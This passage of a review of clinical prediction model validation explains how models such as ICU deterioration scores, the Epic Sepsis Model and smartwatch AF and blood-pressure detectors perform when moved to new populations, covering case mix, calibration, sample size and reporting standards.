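| Reproducibility | Internal validation, or a test on very similar outside patients | New patients from the same ICU |
| Transportability | External validation in the population that will use the model | Smartwatch owners who also wear an ECG patch |
| Clinical benefit | A trial that compares outcomes with and without the model, ideally assigning people at random | Strokes among people who do and do not receive the alarms |

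"External" describes only where the test data came from. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) point out in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* that an external validation may test little more than reproducibility if the test patients closely resemble those used to develop the model. Testing an ICU model in a similar ICU comes close to testing only reproducibility.

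Even a model that is accurate in the intended population may not benefit patients. A smartwatch might correctly detect atrial fibrillation (AF) in people whose doctors would soon have found it anyway, or whose episodes are too brief for treatment to help. Few researchers check whether a model improves care. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) followed up 109 articles that had each introduced a regression-based model. Researchers had later tested the models from 18 articles on other data, and only one article's model had a published study of its effect on care. Yet of the 34 articles whose authors answered a survey, half had models already in clinical use.

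A model can look inaccurate because it helped patients. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of a complication for each of 100 people, and their doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. About 15 people have the complication instead of 30, so the model appears to overestimate risk twofold. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, note that nobody can observe what would have happened to patients without the model.

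### Why success in one population does not guarantee success in another

A model's average error in a population depends on who is in it:

average error = Σ (share of people of type x) × (average error for people of type x)

An external validation measures a model's average error in one population, which depends on the average error for each type of person and how common each type is. To apply the result to another population, researchers have to assume that the average error for each type is the same in both, and that the validation included every type found in the second population.

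Suppose a blood-pressure model has an MAE of 9 mmHg in outpatients under 50 and 14 mmHg in older ones. If 20% of the outpatients are under 50, the overall MAE is 13 mmHg. Among smartwatch users, 80% of whom are under 50, the same errors would average 10 mmHg. But if the outpatients wore finger clips, the 10 mmHg estimate also depends on the sensor working equally well on the wrist, which cannot be tested with data from these outpatients.

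In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) call the difference between the people a model was tested on and its intended users a "validation gap". They recommend describing the gap, stating the assumptions needed to bridge it, and reweighting the test results where possible.

With ordinary training, the rhythm detector of Ding and colleagues did well at an outside hospital in Los Angeles but poorly on wrist recordings from Stanford. The Los Angeles patients were in hospital and wore finger sensors, as the training patients had, so testing on them could not show how the detector would perform on wrist recordings.

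More external validations help only up to a point. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular disease models in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*. After removing the variation caused by small samples, they estimated that a model's true AUROC varies between settings with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.055 on average.

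If τ is known and each validation is very large, the 95% prediction interval for the AUROC in a new setting extends this far either side of the average of k validations:

1.96 × τ × √(1 + 1/k)

When τ is 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.14 after one validation and 0.11 after five, and it approaches 0.10 as validations accumulate. It never disappears, because the new setting can differ from all the earlier ones.

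The CRUSADE model for patients with angina, for example, had an AUROC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87) in its first external validation. After nine validations, the average was 0.69, and the prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good. The first confidence interval applied to the hospital where the model was tested and did not account for differences between hospitals.

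Even these intervals assume that the next setting differs from the earlier ones about as much as they differ from each other. When a model moves from intensive care to healthy people, the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### Comparing the test group with the source

Debray and colleagues propose reading a validation result in three steps:

1. Measure how far the case mix of the test group differs from that of the source.
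2. Measure the model's discrimination and calibration in the test group.
3. Interpret the two together. A good result in a similar group supports reproducibility, and a good result in a different group supports transportability.

For the first step, they fit a "membership model", which estimates whether each person belongs to the source or the test group. It resembles the source-versus-target classifiers used to measure distribution shift, but its inputs include the outcome as well as the predictors. They also compare the average and spread of the clinical model's predicted log-odds between the groups, since a wider spread usually makes cases easier to separate from non-cases.

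They tried the method on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The model used seven patient characteristics and a blood test, and was developed with data from 1,295 patients in primary care.

| Group | Setting | Share with a clot | Membership AUROC | Model's AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Primary care | 22% | | 0.79 | 0 |
| Test 1 | Primary care | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 |
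| Test 2 | Primary care | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Test 3 | Hospital care | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Test 1 mainly assessed reproducibility, because its patients were hard to distinguish from the source patients. The model still overestimated their risk. The intercept of −0.52 means that the actual odds of a clot were about 0.6 times the predicted odds. Tests 2 and 3 assessed transportability, and the AUROC rose in both because the patients were more varied.

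The model had its highest AUROC and worst calibration in Test 3. The actual odds of a clot were about 1.9 times the predicted odds, so hospital patients were more likely to have a clot than primary-care patients with the same recorded characteristics. Debray and colleagues suggest that the model lacked an important predictor. Adjusting its intercept and slope corrected most of the error.

Researchers still use membership models, for example in *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*. The method needs individual records from the source data, which many developers do not release, and it detects differences only in the variables it includes. A membership model that omits sensor type could fail to distinguish finger-clip data from smartwatch data when the people are alike.

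A test group can differ greatly from the ICU patients a model was trained on without being any closer to the intended users. Newborns in intensive care would be easy to distinguish from adult ICU patients, but a model's success in newborns would be weak evidence that it works in healthy adults with smartwatches. Researchers should therefore compare the test group with the intended users as well as with the training patients.

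### How a correct model can lose discrimination

Healthy people often resemble each other more than ICU patients do, which lowers the AUROC of even a correct model. Let L be the log-odds of disease that a correct logistic model gives each person. Suppose L is normally distributed among cases and among non-cases, with the same standard deviation s.

1. Because the model is correct, the log-odds of being a case must rise by exactly 1 when L rises by 1.
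2. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, Bayes' rule gives a rise of (mean of cases − mean of non-cases) / s² per unit of L.
3. The gap between the two means must therefore be s².
4. The difference in L between a random case and a random non-case has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(s² / (s√2)) = Φ(s / √2)

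Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

| Standard deviation s | Gap between cases and non-cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

If the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds is 1.5 in the ICU and 0.75 among healthy people, the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.70 even though the model is still well calibrated: 10% of the healthy people given a 10% risk become ill. Retraining the model on the same inputs would not help, because it already uses them correctly. Only inputs that reveal further differences in risk between people could raise the AUROC.

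Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from testing on more uniform patients. Those patients came from clinical trials, which often admit a narrower range of people than ordinary care does.

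A difference in case mix can also hide a real failure. If the new group is more varied but the inputs predict the outcome less well, the two effects can cancel and leave the AUROC unchanged. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a way to separate the two effects. A simpler first check is to report calibration and the spread of the predicted log-odds with every AUROC.

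### How often ICU models face an outside test

*Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies of machine-learning models that warn of deterioration in ICU patients. Only 39 (11%) included or later received an external validation. The proportion was lower for models that predict death, at 14 of 214 (6.5%).

MIMIC or eICU appeared in 31 of the 39 validated studies, and 12 used no other source. Training a model on one and testing it on the other can show that it works across American hospitals, but both are so widely used that researchers may choose methods that happen to suit these databases.

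AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in the external data (95% interval 0.017 to 0.064). It fell by more than 0.05 in 39% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9%. The largest fall was 0.32 and the largest rise was 0.14. The true average drop may be larger if researchers are less likely to publish poor external results. The review compared only AUROC, not calibration.

All these tests took place in ICUs, since the review excluded studies that included other patients without reporting separate results. It also excluded models that use waveforms. The average loss of 0.037 therefore cannot be used to predict how a model will perform outside the ICU, or how a PPG model will perform.

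Reviews of narrower fields found external tests somewhat more often. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, which covers models for ICU patients, found them in a third of studies, and AUROC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the external data. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of sepsis models for surgical patients, found that 15 of 45 studies tested their main model on later patients, at another centre or through independent investigators. Only nine explicitly analysed calibration.

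### One sepsis model in four health systems

Results can vary greatly even when hospitals use the same product, as they did with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that version on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four US health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For comparison, the researchers set each system's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

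| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Alarm threshold | Specificity | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 20% |

A single threshold would not have worked everywhere. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so Emory's threshold would have missed many more cases in Michigan. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest proportion of alarms that were true, because sepsis was rarest there.

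Case mix probably explains some of the variation in AUROC. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 22 hours in Michigan and 30 in Oregon. Many patients at the first two must have had minor problems, which are easier to distinguish from sepsis. More of the sepsis cases at those two sites also began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues think the model works better on such cases than on infections acquired in hospital.

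The sensitivity of 60% also overstates the model's performance. Following the developer's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour when no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so the model warned of only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before the study began. The results therefore show how much performance varies after local adaptation, but not how the original model would have transferred. The study also did not test whether the alarms saved lives. Epic says 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025.

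### Testing models in healthy people

Healthy people have few of the events that medical models predict. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, reports simulations in which reliable validation needed at least 100 people with the event and 100 without. For a condition that affects 1% of people, that means recruiting about 10,000. A study of 1,000 would include around ten cases. If a model detected nine of the ten, its sensitivity would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to almost 100%.

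Adding patients from a clinic supplies more cases, but these cases may be more severe or easier to detect than those in the general population. That would reintroduce the spectrum bias the study should avoid.

A small study can also give false reassurance about alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

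(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a detector raises no false alarms in 300 healthy people, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three. At that rate, if 1% of users have atrial fibrillation and the detector's sensitivity is 0.92, more than half its alarms would be false. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require testing 3,000 healthy people with no false alarms.

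The sample size in the rule is the number of people, because 300 segments from ten volunteers are not independent. The resulting bound applies only to the period studied. If each of the 300 people wore the watch for one day, the result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 1% per day. At that rate, 97% of users without AF would get at least one false alarm within a year, assuming days are independent.

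Reference standards are usually weaker outside hospital too. A cuff that inflates every half hour misses most changes in pressure, and a brief ECG misses AF that comes and goes. Some studies offer an ECG only to people who receive an alarm, so they can measure what share of alarms are true but not how many cases the device missed. Even in hospital, Wong and colleagues counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics. An infection that someone recovers from at home may never be recorded.

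Leaving out poor signals raises a device's apparent accuracy. Suppose a watch accepts 40% of recordings made during atrial fibrillation (AF) and detects AF in 95% of those. A study that scores only accepted recordings would report a sensitivity of 95%, although the watch detected AF in only 38% of all the AF recordings. Potail and colleagues say every study of cuffless blood pressure should report the share of rejected or missing readings.

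Volunteers may also differ from the people who buy the device. Researchers often exclude people with known heart disease, show participants how to fasten the strap, and remind them to wear it. Customers may be older, have symptoms that worry them, or wear the strap loosely. A test on volunteers supports a claim about customers only if these differences do not affect the model's error, and applying a model to any new population requires a similar assumption.

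### Is broad generalisation the right goal?

In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) object to judging medical models by how widely they work. They imagine a model that helps hospital A prevent outbreaks of a contagious bowel infection but fails at hospital B, which lacks A's programme for controlling antibiotic use. They argue that hospital A should keep using the model, since its failure at B changes nothing for A's patients. In their view, demanding one model for every hospital often produces mediocre performance everywhere, because local practice is highly predictive.

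They still want evidence that a model works on future patients at the same hospital and that its predictions rest on sound reasons. They cite pneumonia patients with asthma, who died less often than other pneumonia patients because they received more intensive care. A model that learned to treat asthma as protective could pass accuracy tests in that hospital and still be dangerous if staff used it to decide who needs less care.

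Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients with similar personal characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched hospital factors such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Unlike Futoma and colleagues, who start from similar facts, Van Calster and colleagues want many more tests in different places to measure how much performance varies.

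No finite number of tests can prove that a model will work at the next hospital, but Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistently good results from tens of varied, recent settings would be reassuring. They object to treating one good result as permanent proof.

Sperrin and colleagues ask who a model is "valid for". Their example is a model for diagnosing heart attacks, developed in Manchester. Testing it in Australia and New Zealand is very useful to hospitals there but provides little evidence of how well it works in Manchester. They consider a careful internal validation sufficient if the training data are plentiful and already represent the intended users. la Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be misled*, likewise argue that external validation is often neither sufficient nor necessary before use. A model trained on ICU patients but intended for healthy people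 cannot be exempted from external validation on these grounds, because its training data do not represent its intended users.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go furthest, arguing in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. The model can first run in "silent mode", in which software records its predictions without showing them to staff, and researchers later compare them with patients' outcomes. The hospital then fine-tunes the model on these data.

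Testing a model locally in silent mode suits large hospitals, which record outcomes as part of care. A small hospital with 20 relevant cases a year would need five years to collect 100, and by then its patients and equipment might have changed. Hospitals also need evidence to decide which models are worth testing, and outside studies can provide it. Silent mode can measure accuracy but not clinical benefit, since nobody acts on the predictions. Sperrin and colleagues add that maintaining a separate version of a model for every site is hard.

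All these researchers want evidence from the place where people will use the model, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. For a consumer device, however, the case against broad generalisation is much weaker. Futoma and colleagues contrast machine-learning models with thermometers, which follow the same physics everywhere. A single blood-pressure algorithm sold to millions of smartwatch owners is much closer to a thermometer than to a hospital's own tool. The owners have no local team to test it and no routine record of their true blood pressure, so the company has to test it across the whole range of people who may buy it.

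### Reporting guidance and device standards in 2026

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study followed TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024 for reporting studies that develop or test prediction models. One of its items is to state how the development and test data differ in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome. The checklist sets no minimum accuracy and does not require external validation.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge such studies. Like the original PROBAST, it assesses risk of bias separately from applicability, which Sperrin and colleagues describe as whether a study's population and setting match the reviewer's question. A test of an ICU model in a second ICU could have a low risk of bias and still not apply to healthy people.

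Blood-pressure devices also have technical standards, which Potail and colleagues review. ISO 81060-2, for cuffs that take single readings, limits the average error to about 5 mmHg and the standard deviation of the errors to about 8 mmHg. ISO 81060-3 covers continuous non-invasive devices and tests absolute accuracy and the ability to follow changes, but it explicitly excludes errors caused by movement. IEEE 1708 covers only wearable cuffless devices, including those that take single readings or measure every beat.

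The cuff limits are a poor test of a device that relies on personal calibration. In the earlier example, where people's pressure varied around their usual value with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, a device could show each user's long-term average without using its sensor and still meet both limits. Mukkamala and colleagues, cited by Potail and colleagues, consider the cuff standard inappropriate for cuffless devices. The European Society of Hypertension recommends tests suited to what each device does and how it is calibrated.

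Potail and colleagues arrange the evidence for such devices in five stages: stored recordings, the laboratory, daily life, long-term use with recalibration, and effects on treatment and health. They placed six representative studies on a similar scale. All six trained models to estimate blood pressure from a PPG, alone or with an ECG. None tested the models in daily life or measured their effect on patients' health.
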